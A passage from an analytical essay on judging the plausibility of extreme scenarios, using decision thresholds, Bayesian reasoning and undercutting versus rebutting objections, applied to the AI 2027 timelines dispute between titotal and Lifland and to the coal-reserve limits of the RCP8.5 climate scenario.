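If a town can spend £1 million on a sea wall to prevent £200 million of flood damage, the wall is worth building when the probability of the flood is above 1/200, or 0.5 per cent. A critic who lowers the estimated probability from 10 per cent to 2 per cent has made a large correction, but the town should still build the wall. She would have to lower it below 0.5 per cent to change the decision. If the wall instead cost a quarter of the loss, the threshold would be 25 per cent, and the wall would not be worth building even at the original 10 per cent. Whether a scenario is worth planning for therefore depends on the cost of the precaution relative to the loss, as well as on the scenario's probability.

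The formula assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a share s, the threshold rises to C/(s × L), so a wall that prevents half the damage is worth building only if p is above 1 per cent. The formula also treats a 1 per cent chance of losing £200 million as equal to a certain loss of £2 million. A town that could never recover from the flood should pay more than £2 million to avoid that chance, which lowers the threshold. Because p covers every route to the loss, a critic who rules out the coal route still has to count the probability of the others.

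As L grows, the threshold approaches zero, so a terrible enough scenario would justify any precaution on almost no evidence. Defenders of the precautionary principle therefore usually require some minimum of evidence that the danger is real before they consider its size. Katzav's test could serve as that minimum.

An extreme scenario may displace a more useful one, even if nobody uses it to plan sea walls. Van Vuuren and colleagues point out that climate modelling groups can run only a few scenarios because each takes so much computing. They ask for a high scenario that is "as high as plausible" and expect it to be less likely than those in the middle of the range, so low probability alone would not be a reason to exclude it.

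### When nobody can give a probability

The threshold is easy to apply to a known probability, but some philosophers doubt that climate science can supply one. Katzav, Thompson and colleagues, in *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections* (2021), imagine a ten-day weather forecast based on five runs of a model. None of the runs shows rain, so the forecaster reports a 0 per cent chance of it, and the organiser of an outdoor event makes no plans for rain. But five dry runs don't show that rain is impossible. Collections of climate models carry a similar risk, because each model is its builders' best guess and the guesses share errors. In 2013 the IPCC allowed for this by treating the range that covered 90 per cent of model results for temperature as only "likely", meaning at least a 66 per cent chance. This allowed for up to about a one in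 three chance of a result outside the range, instead of one in ten.

Katzav adds the example of the Atlantic's main circulation. Around 2010, climate models could simulate its collapse this century only if modellers added about ten times as much fresh water as scientists think caused past collapses. Nobody knew how much this flaw distorted the predictions, so nobody could use them to calculate a trustworthy probability of collapse.

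Dethier (2023), in *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models*, defends the use of probabilities. As Katzav reports the argument, Dethier holds that a simplified model can still be reliable, and that a critic needs a specific reason to distrust it in each case. Katzav replies that scientists have no independent way to tell how a model's known errors affect its predictions, because the models are their main tool for working that out. He doesn't object to simplification as such. The Atlantic example supports Katzav's view of that prediction, but it is weaker support for giving up probabilities throughout climate science, although he argues that similar flaws affect most of what the models predict.

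An upper limit on the probability may be enough for a planner. Possibility theory, a branch of mathematics, can express such a limit by grading outcomes from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible). The grade of "A or B" is the higher of the two grades, whereas the probabilities of separate outcomes add up. Ten models that agree therefore make an outcome no more possible than one model does, which suits models that share their errors.

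Katzav describes how Le Cozannet and colleagues applied the theory in 2017 to sea-level rise under RCP8.5. The IPCC had given at least a 66 per cent chance of a rise between 0.52 and 0.98 metres by 2100. Le Cozannet and colleagues gave that range a grade of 1 and everything outside it a grade of 0.34 or less. They then combined three estimates of the greatest possible rise, weighting 1.5 metres at 0.5, 2 metres at 0.4 and 5 metres at 0.1. They treat an outcome's grade as a ceiling on its probability. Only the 5-metre estimate allows a rise of more than 2 metres, so the ceiling for such a rise is at most 0.1 × 0.34, or 3.4 per cent. A planner whose threshold is 10 per cent can ignore it without knowing its exact probability. If the threshold is 0.5 per cent, a ceiling of 3.4 per cent doesn't show whether the planner can ignore it.

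Katzav objects that these ceilings bring back the probabilities they were meant to replace, because the 0.34 comes from the IPCC's 66 per cent. That is a fair reason not to treat the ceilings as exact. But a planner still has to act, and a rough ceiling far below the threshold is a better guide than no estimate.

If the defensible probabilities fall on both sides of the threshold, the verdict depends on who bears the burden of proof. A town deciding whether to build a cheap wall against a ruinous flood has good reason to put that burden on those who want to ignore the flood. But a finance ministry choosing one growth path for next year's budget has good reason to require proof from whoever proposes an extreme one.

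### How much evidence it takes

Bayes' rule tells a critic how strong the evidence must be to bring a probability below the threshold. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the assumption is true than if it is false. Evidence against an assumption has a ratio below 1. Moving from 10 per cent (1 to 9) to 0.5 per cent (1 to 199) takes a ratio of 9/199, or about 1/22. The evidence must therefore be about 22 times as probable if the assumption is false as it would be if the assumption were true.

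The table gives this figure for other cases.

| Starting probability | To reach 5% | To reach 0.5% | To reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 | 199 | 999 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 22 | 111 |
| 2% | already below | 4.1 | 20 |

A ratio of 22 is hard to reach. Evidence with a 90 per cent chance of appearing if the assumption is false must have only about a 4 per cent chance of appearing if it is true. Many objections rest on much weaker evidence. Suppose a year of disappointing revenue at AI companies had a 60 per cent chance of happening if AI 2027's assumptions about progress are false and a 30 per cent chance if they are true. That ratio is only 2, so someone who began at 10 per cent would move to just over 5 per cent and would still consider AI 2027 a serious possibility.

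The same disappointing year could overturn a central estimate. Someone who thinks the assumptions are 60 per cent likely to be true would drop to 43 per cent. A ratio of 1/1.5 would have been enough to lower that estimate to 50 per cent.

People often disagree about the starting probability that an assumption is true, and Bayes' rule can't settle that disagreement. To get down to 0.5 per cent, someone who starts at 30 per cent needs evidence that is 85 times as probable if the assumption is false as if it is true, while someone who starts at 2 per cent needs evidence that is only four times as probable. Critics can reduce the confusion by stating this likelihood ratio separately from their own starting probability, so that readers can apply it to theirs.

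Counting scenarios is a poor way to choose a starting point. Curry suggested in 2010 that the number of combinations of population, income and energy use that lead to a given forcing would give some sense of its likelihood. In a later post, *What's the worst case?* (also the title of Betz's paper), she notes that an earlier review had found about 40 storylines with forcing near that of RCP8.5, while only one baseline in a newer set reached it. Betz calls inferring likelihood from such counts the frequency fallacy. Modellers do not draw scenarios at random from all possible futures, so a count mostly reflects which combinations they chose to try. It also helps to state likelihood as a number. In the later post, Curry finds it difficult to argue that the scenario is impossible and then classes it as "borderline impossible", which a reader could take to mean one chance in fifty or one in a million.

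### Whether values belong in the standard

A threshold based on costs and losses makes the standard of proof depend on what people care about. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this is unavoidable in science, though some readers will find it improper in a scientific dispute. He reasoned that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one, and that decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We rightly want more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

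Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let other people decide what to do with it. Rudner had anticipated this answer and held that reporting a probability already means accepting a hypothesis about how strong the evidence is. Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in 2000 with the case of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists who examined the livers of exposed rats had to classify ambiguous slides as cancerous or not, long before anyone calculated a probability. Calling more of the doubtful slides cancerous leads to more false alarms but fewer missed dangers.

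Betz defended value-free science against this argument in 2013. He said that scientists can avoid weighing the consequences of error by hedging their findings until they are beyond reasonable doubt, for example by reporting a wide range instead of a single figure. But a range wide enough to meet that standard may be too wide to use. An estimate of "between 0.01 and 30 per cent" is hard to dispute, but it would not help the town decide about its sea wall.

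Jeffrey's division of labour works fairly well for disputes about scenarios. A critic can publish a probability estimate of 1 per cent, and people with different thresholds can each apply it to their own decisions. Calling an assumption "implausible" obscures this division because it combines an estimate with a threshold. Douglas's point still applies to the choices critics make in producing the estimate, such as which past cases to count, and they should disclose those choices.

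Douglas also holds that values may affect how much evidence we require but may not stand in for evidence. Her distinction helps us assess another of Pielke's complaints, that Elisabeth Lloyd and Naomi Oreskes judge scientific claims by whose political interests they serve. Lloyd and Oreskes have criticised the convention by which climate scientists decline to link an extreme event to climate change until someone has done a formal study. They warn that this leads people to underestimate the danger and prepare too little, and that it feeds contrarian claims that the science is uncertain. Poor preparation is a harm that results from wrongly denying a link, so it is a legitimate reason to adjust the standard of proof. But even an accurate "we don't know" would feed contrarian claims, so Pielke's accusation has some force against that part of their argument, though not against the part about preparation.

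### Official standards

US environmental regulations once set a standard of this kind. From 1978, federal agencies that lacked important information about a project's environmental effects had to analyze the worst case. The White House Council on Environmental Quality replaced this requirement in 1986, after complaints that it encouraged endless speculation. Under the new rule, 40 CFR 1502.22, agencies had to consider catastrophic impacts even if their probability was low, provided that the analysis was supported by "credible scientific evidence" and not based on "pure conjecture". Like Katzav's test, the rule set a minimum for the evidence but none for the probability, so people who wanted an agency to consider a disaster had to show a credible way for it to happen, but not that it was likely. The Council moved the provision to section 1502.21 in 2020 and rescinded all its regulations of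 this kind in 2025, so the wording can now serve only as a model.

The British government plans for emergencies with a "reasonable worst-case scenario". Officials discount highly unlikely variations of each risk, such as a pandemic or a national power failure, and use the worst plausible version that remains. The National Risk Register, whose 2025 edition still uses this method, then places each scenario in a band of likelihood. The lowest band for accidents and natural hazards is below 0.2 per cent over five years, so an emergency can stay in the register at a probability well under the sea wall's 0.5 per cent. Officials discount variations within a type of emergency, so they leave out the most extreme pandemics without dismissing pandemics as a whole.

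In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, that criticises federal agencies for using RCP8.5. It describes RCP8.5 as a worst-case scenario based on highly unlikely assumptions, including more coal use than estimates of recoverable reserves would allow, and objects to presenting it as a likely outcome. The order tells agencies to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions only where the law requires it or the assumptions are otherwise pertinent to the decision, but it gives no figure for "highly unlikely". This reverses the default of the 1986 rule, since an official now needs a reason to include an unlikely scenario. The exception for pertinent scenarios could still be wide. For example, a flood with a 1 per cent chance is unlikely, but it is pertinent to a town that can prevent it for a two-hundredth of the cost of the damage.

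## Tell a missing justification from evidence of falsity

Many objections to a scenario show that its writer had no good reason for an assumption. Such an objection justifies removing the probability that the reason had added, but not lowering it further. The assumption's probability may have been well above the agreed threshold for implausibility before anyone argued for it. A critic who overlooks this will treat a bad argument for an assumption as proof that it is false.

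### Undercutting and rebutting objections

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can defeat a reason for believing something. Suppose a visitor to a factory sees a widget that looks red and concludes that it is red. The supervisor then mentions that red lamps light the assembly line. Red and white widgets both look red under those lamps, so the widget's appearance no longer supports the visitor's conclusion, but the lamps are no reason to think the widget is white. Pollock called this an undercutting defeater. If the supervisor had instead said that the factory makes only white widgets, she would have given the visitor a reason to think the conclusion false, which Pollock called a rebutting defeater.

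An undercutting objection removes the reason given for a scenario's assumption without showing the assumption false, while a rebutting objection gives evidence that it is false. If an assumption has a starting probability of 10 per cent, an argument for it with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises that probability to about 31 per cent by Bayes' rule. An undercutting objection that shows the argument provides no support returns the probability to 10 per cent, and lowering it further requires evidence against the assumption.

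| Situation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has argued for the assumption yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The argument is sound | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| A critic refutes the argument | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The argument is sound, but contrary evidence has a ratio of 1/4 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| A critic refutes the argument and also has the contrary evidence | 1 to 36 | 2.7% |

Refuting the argument for the assumption returns its probability to 10 per cent, not to zero. Contrary evidence can also lower the probability to 10 per cent while leaving the argument intact. A defender can get back to 31 per cent after an undercutting objection by repairing the argument, but has to answer the contrary evidence after a rebutting one. Real objections often weaken an argument without refuting it. If the argument's likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 2, for example, the probability falls from 31 to 18 per cent.

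An undercutting objection can still have a large effect. If one argument had raised an assumption's probability from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, refuting that argument would return the probability to 1 per cent. But the objection alone justifies calling an assumption implausible only if the assumption was already implausible before the argument, and people who started from different probabilities will return to different ones.

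### Ignorance and incredulity

A critic who treats a missing justification as evidence of falsity is arguing from ignorance, concluding that an assumption is false because nobody has shown that it is true. Defenders make the same mistake when they keep an assumption because nobody has disproved it. John Locke, who named the argument in 1690, used the term more narrowly for demanding that an opponent either accept a proof or produce a better one.

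Failing to find evidence counts against a claim if someone has looked where the evidence ought to be. Suppose a drilling survey has an 80 per cent chance of finding a coal seam if there is one, and never reports a seam that isn't there. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, which lowers a 10 per cent chance of a seam to about 2 per cent. If the survey had only a 10 per cent chance of finding the seam, the ratio would be 0.9 and the chance of a seam would fall only to about 9 per cent. So a critic who says "there is no evidence for this" should also say how likely it is that evidence would have turned up by now if the assumption were true.

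The argument from incredulity substitutes the speaker's disbelief for missing evidence, as in "I can't see how that could happen, so it won't." How much that disbelief is worth as evidence depends on how accurate it has been before. If an engineer disbelieved in nine out of ten designs that later failed and three out of ten that worked, she was a third as likely to disbelieve in a design that worked as in one that failed. Her disbelief in a new design would then lower its chance of working from 10 per cent to under 4. Disbelief from someone who disbelieves in almost every new design, whether or not it works, is almost no evidence.

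### titotal's objections to the AI 2027 model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind AI 2027. He had read the write-up and the code, about 300 lines, and Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it was published. Titotal offered no rival forecast, saying his own would be shaky too.

He mainly criticised the assumption of superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The modellers had given four reasons for expecting growth of this general kind.

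The forecasters pointed out that METR's data showed a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024–2025, against seven months for 2019–2025. titotal replied that a single jump to a faster but steady rate would produce the same pattern. METR had suggested that training models to act as agents might have given a one-time boost. This objection weakens the evidence for steady acceleration without showing that the assumption is false, since the recent data fit steady acceleration as well as they fit a jump.

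The authors also argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. According to rumour, GPT-4 was released seven months after training and Grok 3 about one month after. titotal showed that this supports the opposite conclusion. If an older model was ready seven months before its release and a newer one only one month before, the gap between them was six months longer than the release dates suggest, so the same improvement took more time. He did slightly more than undercut the authors' reason, because he turned it into weak evidence for slower growth.

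The other two reasons were more conceptual. One was that people need fewer new skills to go from week-long to year-long tasks than from hour-long to week-long tasks. The forecasters guessed that the later step was about twice as easy. This agrees with the 10 per cent figure, because each step is roughly six doublings and 0.9⁶ is 0.53. titotal thought an amateur could do a week's job by following tutorials but that a year's job needed real experience. He added that AI systems have fewer examples of long tasks to learn from. A shortage of examples could slow growth at long horizons, so this is the start of a rebuttal, but he had no measurements and warned readers that he had never worked in an AI lab.

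The last reason was that a superhuman AI should be able to do tasks of any length, which would make its time horizon infinite. The authors themselves had doubts about this. titotal's first response was based partly on incredulity. He wrote that an AI able to do thousand-year tasks would have to be a superintelligence. He withdrew the remark after someone pointed out that some existing software represents a thousand person-years of work, but he still rejected the idea of an infinite horizon.

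He also objected that the 10 per cent was a fixed number with no range, even though the results depend heavily on it. This is a reason to doubt the forecast's precision, but not to favour a later date, because the true figure could also be higher than 10 per cent. At 15 per cent, the earlier result of 37 months would fall to 28.

### Several curves, one set of data

METR's data covered 11 models. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the data, each with three adjustable numbers, and they fitted almost equally well. One was the authors' type of curve without the allowance for AI speeding up research, and it reached an infinite horizon by 2030. The other, which he made up for the comparison, gave a horizon of a few months at that date. He then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which data points to trust. The table gives the dates when these six curves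 reach the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland required for a superhuman coder.

| Curve | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter, early data ignored | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's inputs | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| titotal's gentler acceleration | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
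| Steady growth at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at ten hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of these curves and did not think them equally likely. When two curves fit equally well, the data are about as probable on one as on the other, which gives a likelihood ratio near 1. The data therefore leave the choice between them where it was. Anyone who thought the fast curve likelier before looking at METR's data may still think so afterwards, but can't cite the data as the reason.

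When titotal fitted the forecast's type of curve to the data, the best fit had a first doubling of 4.6 months, with each later doubling 8.4 per cent shorter. These values are close to the forecast's assumptions of 4.5 months and 10 per cent. So the objection that the curve lacks empirical support can't mean that the data contradict it. The data are compatible with acceleration of about the assumed strength, and also with no acceleration.

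### The write-up, the code and the past

Some of titotal's objections were that published material about AI 2027 didn't match the forecast's code. The graph illustrating the argument for early 2027 on the AI 2027 website had not come from the forecasting model. Its caption described each doubling as 15 per cent easier instead of 10. The graph also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two oldest AI models in METR's data. Kokotajlo and Alexander had posted versions with newer AI models added, as weak evidence that the forecast was on course. Lifland compared the graph with simulation runs that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027 and agreed that it did not represent them. A new AI model that lands on a hand-drawn curve does little to confirm a forecast that came from a different curve. The objection therefore undercuts the claim of confirmation, but it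 isn't evidence about when superhuman coders will arrive.

titotal made a similar complaint about RE-Bench, where the simulation did not use the published curve fitted to past scores. The curve predicted that AI would match the best humans between early 2026 and early 2027, but Jurkovic's range for the same event began in August 2025. titotal first called this a falsehood, then apologised because the forecasters' own ranges did appear in a table. He still thought the write-up gave the wrong impression.

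The fitted curve also needed a ceiling, which the authors set at a score of 2.0. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, it came out at about 0.5. Lifland answered that reference solutions to the tasks already scored 1.0, so a ceiling of 0.5 made no sense. That is a good objection to the alternative fit, which titotal didn't believe either, but it doesn't justify choosing 2.0. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never have reached the 1.5 that the authors attributed to the best humans.

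The objection that came closest to showing an assumption false concerned the allowance for AI speeding up AI research. The model raised this speed-up smoothly from its present value to a much higher one at the arrival of a superhuman coder. titotal ran the equation backwards and found that it made progress in 2025 about two-thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic, a co-author of the model, had estimated that AI tools sped up progress on algorithms by only 3 to 30 per cent over roughly that period. The equation and the estimate can't both be right. A critic who distrusts the estimate could reject it instead of the equation, but the authors couldn't easily reject a co-author's estimate. titotal also found that the median superexponential curve no longer matched METR's past data once the model included this allowance.

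titotal found that removing the speed-up from the method Lifland preferred made the median date four years later.

### The authors' reply

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo and awarded titotal $500 under the group's programme for reported errors. He agreed that the graph had been misleading and that the argument from shorter release delays was wrong, and they withdrew that argument. He said they should have made clear that they had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgement and that even their "exponential" case accelerates once AI begins to speed up research. He also accepted that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model.

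He did not accept that the conclusion had to be abandoned. An updated version of the model, published online that month, used a range instead of a fixed value for how much shorter each doubling was than the last. Its two methods gave median dates of 2029 and 2030 for superhuman coders, but still put the probability of their arrival by the end of 2027 at roughly 25 to 40 per cent. Someone very confident that growth had no built-in acceleration would get a much lower figure, but still over 10 per cent if they accepted the rest of the model. He considered a date with that much probability a serious possibility.

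Dropping an assumption and seeing what remains is a good way to answer an undercutting objection. titotal had shown that the built-in acceleration lacked support but had not shown that it was false. Lifland's figure of over 10 per cent was for readers who went further and treated it as false. The weakness in this answer is its condition, "if they accepted the rest of the model". The rest included the speed-up from AI research, and Lifland said that he and Kokotajlo had not had time to study titotal's objections to that part. He defended the speed-up's effect as intuitively reasonable.

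The reply originally said that titotal's criticisms would not significantly shift the authors' overall median. Lifland later struck this out and wrote that changes made because of the critique might plausibly do so.

### What the model added to its authors' judgement

The two sides also disagreed about method. titotal, coming from physics, wanted a model to have strong conceptual justification or a record of matching existing data before anyone based decisions on it. Lifland answered that several important factors have no good data yet, and that leaving them out would be worse than estimating them by judgement. He seems right that forecasting this subject requires judgement. A rule against using judgement would also exclude METR's long-run curve, since someone has to judge that the old rate will continue and decide what time horizon counts as a superhuman coder.

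But running a number chosen by judgement through a simulation does not make it better supported. titotal counted nine parameters in the simpler method and about five more in the other. When people choose that many numbers by intuition, the output depends largely on who chooses them. The forecasters from FutureSearch used the same framework and got a median of 2032, while Lifland and Jurkovic got 2027 or 2028. A result of 2027 would be strong evidence only if the model would probably have given a different result had 2027 been wrong, and with so many free choices it might not have. Lifland agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast, and that he had probably fitted some of them to his existing beliefs without meaning to.

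The model still did more than reflect existing opinions, because it helped change the minds of Lifland, who developed it with Jurkovic, and Kokotajlo. According to AI Futures Project's published record of their views, Lifland's median forecast for artificial general intelligence moved from 2035 to 2032 in December 2024, partly because early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he had expected. Kokotajlo's moved from 2027 to 2028, and he cited the argument behind the model's more complicated method as the main reason. Refuting the model should have undone its influence on them, making Lifland's forecast later and, other things being equal, Kokotajlo's slightly earlier.

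Lifland also defended the model as the "least bad" one available and challenged critics to do better. This is close to the demand that Locke described. The best available model is the one to consult first, but it may still be too poor to support a date, and a critic can show that without building another. As Lifland also argued, publishing the model was useful because it let titotal check the assumptions and code and find the faults.

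titotal's own conclusions need the same scrutiny. He wrote that he was confident a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself very rapidly without more computing power, would not work. Nothing in his case against the timelines model supports that claim, which needs evidence of its own. His advice to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty follows much more directly. Under uncertainty that great, however, an early date should keep some probability as well.

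### Later revisions of the model

In July 2025 Lifland moved his median for artificial general intelligence from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the timelines model and evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. The replacement model of December 2025 made a larger difference. With Lifland's median inputs and superexponential growth, it gave December 2031 for a superhuman coder, about five years later than the January 2027 date from the old time-horizon method.

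| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI in research before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mainly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| Counting computing power for experiments as a limit on progress | 1 year |

About 0.6 of a year of this came from time horizons at 80 per cent success growing more slowly than expected. The group says that improvements to the model mattered more than new evidence.

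Two faults made the old model overestimate how much AI would speed up progress. The first was an unintended assumption that software improvements would not get harder to find. In the model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would permanently improve twice as fast, however many of the easy ideas researchers had already used up. The second was a bug in the rule for filling in speed-ups between present systems and a superhuman coder, which explained about half of the overestimate in that part of the model. titotal had criticised the same rule, but he may have found a different fault.

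The correction shows how far a probability can fall without much evidence of falsity. The chance of a superhuman coder arriving before the old model's median date fell from 50 per cent to 9 per cent in the new model. Most of the lost probability had come from the way the old model was built. The correction also weakens Lifland's June 2025 defence, because his "over 10 per cent" had depended on the part of the model that later changed most.

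The group kept the superexponential curve, titotal's main target. It now defended the curve with the argument about infinite horizons that it had hedged in April 2025, while acknowledging that the argument depends on how one interprets horizon lengths. In the December write-up, the group also warned readers plainly for the first time that only some of the model's values came from data and that the rest were "intuitive guesses".

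By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had accepted much of the case against relying on time horizons, writing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew which horizon, if any, corresponded to full automation of coding, and disagreement about superexponential growth could lead to vastly different dates. They added two other ways of estimating the date, based on AI company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

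The simplest version of the calculation for programmers assumes that the gain from AI, meaning the speed-up factor minus 1, doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo put the present speed-up at a factor of 2, the doubling time at five months and the speed-up needed for an Automated Coder at 20. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. If the present speed-up were only 1.04, which he treated as about the lowest reasonable value, the gain would have to grow from 0.04 to 19. That would take 44 months and give a date in spring 2030.

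This method removes much of the dispute about the shape of the curve, but its inputs are still partly guesses. Kokotajlo felt somewhat more confident because all three methods gave him similar dates. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a note that the authors may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. The methods' agreement is therefore weaker support than agreement between three independent measurements would be.

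The assumption that AI would already be speeding up AI research considerably, which had lost most support in December 2025, later gained support from a new estimate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration was due to AI. All of the update's forecasters now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a system that can replace a company's human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance somewhat below 50 per cent and worried that some people were overreacting. METR's estimate is a separate reason for a similar belief, and it does not fix the old equation or resolve titotal's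 objections to it. The faults in the old model gave no grounds for concluding that no such speed-up was coming.

A rebutting objection to the same forecasts needs its own evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam cites internal data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He argues that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend implies. If he is right, the curve describes real work wrongly, and a better theoretical argument for it would not change that. His data cover a few months and include little or nothing from Anthropic, the company that METR's estimate concerns, so the two findings could both be correct.

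## Test the assumption against physical limits and the scenario's own logic

Most evidence against an assumption only makes it less probable, but a physical limit or a contradiction can reduce its probability to zero. If a scenario takes more ore out of a mine than the mine contains, the likelihood ratio is zero, so the assumption's odds fall to zero whatever they were at the start. A breached limit is therefore the strongest objection a critic can raise, but it is also easy to claim too soon.

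Suppose a plan sends a 40-tonne lorry over a bridge with a 30-tonne limit. To refute the plan, a critic has to show that the bridge would fail under that load (engineers usually post a limit well below the breaking load), that the lorry will still be too heavy when it reaches the bridge, and that no other road leads to the same place. If she is 90 per cent sure of each point, and the points are independent, she is only 73 per cent sure of all three, so the plan could still have up to a 27 per cent chance of working.

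A limit counts against an assumption only if it rules out the value the scenario uses, as AI 2027's timelines model illustrates. The model's superexponential curve reaches the time horizon that Lifland's forecast needs about eight months before it reaches an infinite one, which looks absurd. A critic who objects to the infinite horizon still has to show that the curve is already wrong when it reaches the horizon the forecast needs.

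### How much coal RCP8.5 burns

The best-known argument against RCP8.5 based on a limit concerns coal. *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question* (Ritchie and Dowlatabadi, working paper 2016, journal article 2017) puts the scenario's coal use between 2000 and 2100 at about 40,000 exajoules (EJ). For comparison, the world used about 550 EJ of energy from all sources in 2015. That year, Germany's federal geological institute estimated the world's hard coal reserves at 15,300 EJ. RCP8.5 therefore assumes coal use of about 2.6 times those reserves.

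The two figures cover slightly different things. The scenario's total starts in 2000, and the world had already burned roughly 2,000 EJ of it by 2015. The reserves figure excludes lignite, a low-grade coal, which would add perhaps a tenth. Correcting for both differences lowers the ratio to about 2.2.

Pielke writes in *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy* that the scenario needs five times the proven coal reserves. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017), in *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?*, cite estimates of recoverable coal from 8,000 to 25,500 EJ. RCP8.5's 40,000 EJ is five times the lowest of these estimates and 1.6 times the highest. The scenario therefore exceeds the whole range, though the size of the excess depends on which estimate is used.

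RCP8.5 is not the only scenario that uses more coal than reserves contain. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi checked 223 baseline runs from the IPCC's fifth assessment and found that all of them exceeded reserves by 2100, with 60 per cent using more than twice the reserves. Even the three lower pathways, which assume climate policy, use between 14,400 and 20,200 EJ of coal, so at least one of them also exceeds reserves. This means either that modellers across the field made the same mistake or that reserves are the wrong limit to test coal use against.

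### Reserves and resources

Reserves are known deposits that companies could extract at current prices with current technology. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi use "resources" to mean all the coal that geologists estimate to be in the ground, including undiscovered seams and seams too deep or thin to be worth mining. Some writers use the word only for coal outside the reserves. The total in the ground is a physical limit, whereas reserves depend on prices, equipment and law.

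Van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the new climate scenarios, rely on this difference. They acknowledge that their High scenario uses considerably more fossil fuel than the total reserves, but reply that it uses considerably less than the total resources, so "future technologies and price trends" could make it possible. They are defending a scenario with lower emissions than RCP8.5, and they refer to all fossil fuels together without giving quantities. Their reply shows that the High scenario doesn't use up the fuel in the ground, but not that anyone could mine the extra fuel at a price customers would pay.

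Whether RCP8.5's coal use is plausible depends on whether coal outside today's reserves can become cheap enough to mine on a vast scale this century. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi say long-term studies can't assume this and should count only assessed reserves. If they are right, RCP8.5's coal use is out of reach, but otherwise the fact that it exceeds today's reserves shows very little about whether it is plausible.

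Many modellers adopted the opposite premise, which came from an influential 1997 survey of fossil fuels by the energy economist Hans-Holger Rogner. Oil companies have used up their reserves many times over, yet for decades the remaining reserves have stayed at about 30 to 50 years of production, because companies keep finding oil and learning to extract more of it. Rogner treated all known fossil resources as future reserves. He assumed that extraction becomes 1 per cent more productive each year, so a deposit that costs $40 a barrel to extract today would cost about $24 in 50 years.

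Coal has not followed this pattern. Its price and output both roughly doubled between 1990 and the mid-2010s, which should have turned marginal deposits into reserves. But the energy in the estimated reserves fell by two-thirds, and the reserves went from more than 300 years of production to less than 100. Mining accounts for up to 80 per cent of the decline since 2000. Much of the rest came from better surveys and stricter definitions. When the US Geological Survey re-examined older estimates, it found regions where companies could mine less than half of the coal, and only a tenth at a profit.

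This is good evidence that high prices don't automatically turn coal resources into reserves, but weaker evidence that they never will. The price doubled, and a larger rise might have a larger effect. A country with a century of coal reserves also has little reason to pay for proving more, so the lack of new reserves may partly reflect a lack of searching. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi respond that geologists already know where most of the coal is, and that the uncertainty is about how much of it is worth mining. I find this convincing, but it makes the limit economic rather than physical.

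They compare counting all coal resources as future reserves to putting the oceans on a supply curve for drinking water. But several dry countries do drink desalinated seawater, because they need it enough to pay for it. A huge total doesn't guarantee a cheap supply, but people may still use the resource at a high enough price.

The assumed amount of recoverable coal has a large effect on the probability of RCP8.5. An earlier study by Capellán-Pérez and colleagues put that probability at 12 per cent, giving equal weight to estimates of recoverable coal published between 1913 and 2008. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi object that more than 30 per cent of those estimates exceed today's upper bound. They argue that dropping the outdated estimates would make the probability "virtually zero", but they did not rerun the calculation, and their conclusion depends on the recent upper bound being right. Still,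 giving a 1913 estimate the same weight as a modern survey is hard to defend, so 12 per cent looks too high.

### Ways round the coal limit

Ritchie and Dowlatabadi name one technology that could get round the limit, underground coal gasification. Engineers set fire to a coal seam underground and pipe the resulting gas to the surface, which would give access to coal too deep to mine. According to a 1985 estimate, this could expand reserves by up to 300 per cent, enough to supply all the coal burned in RCP8.5.

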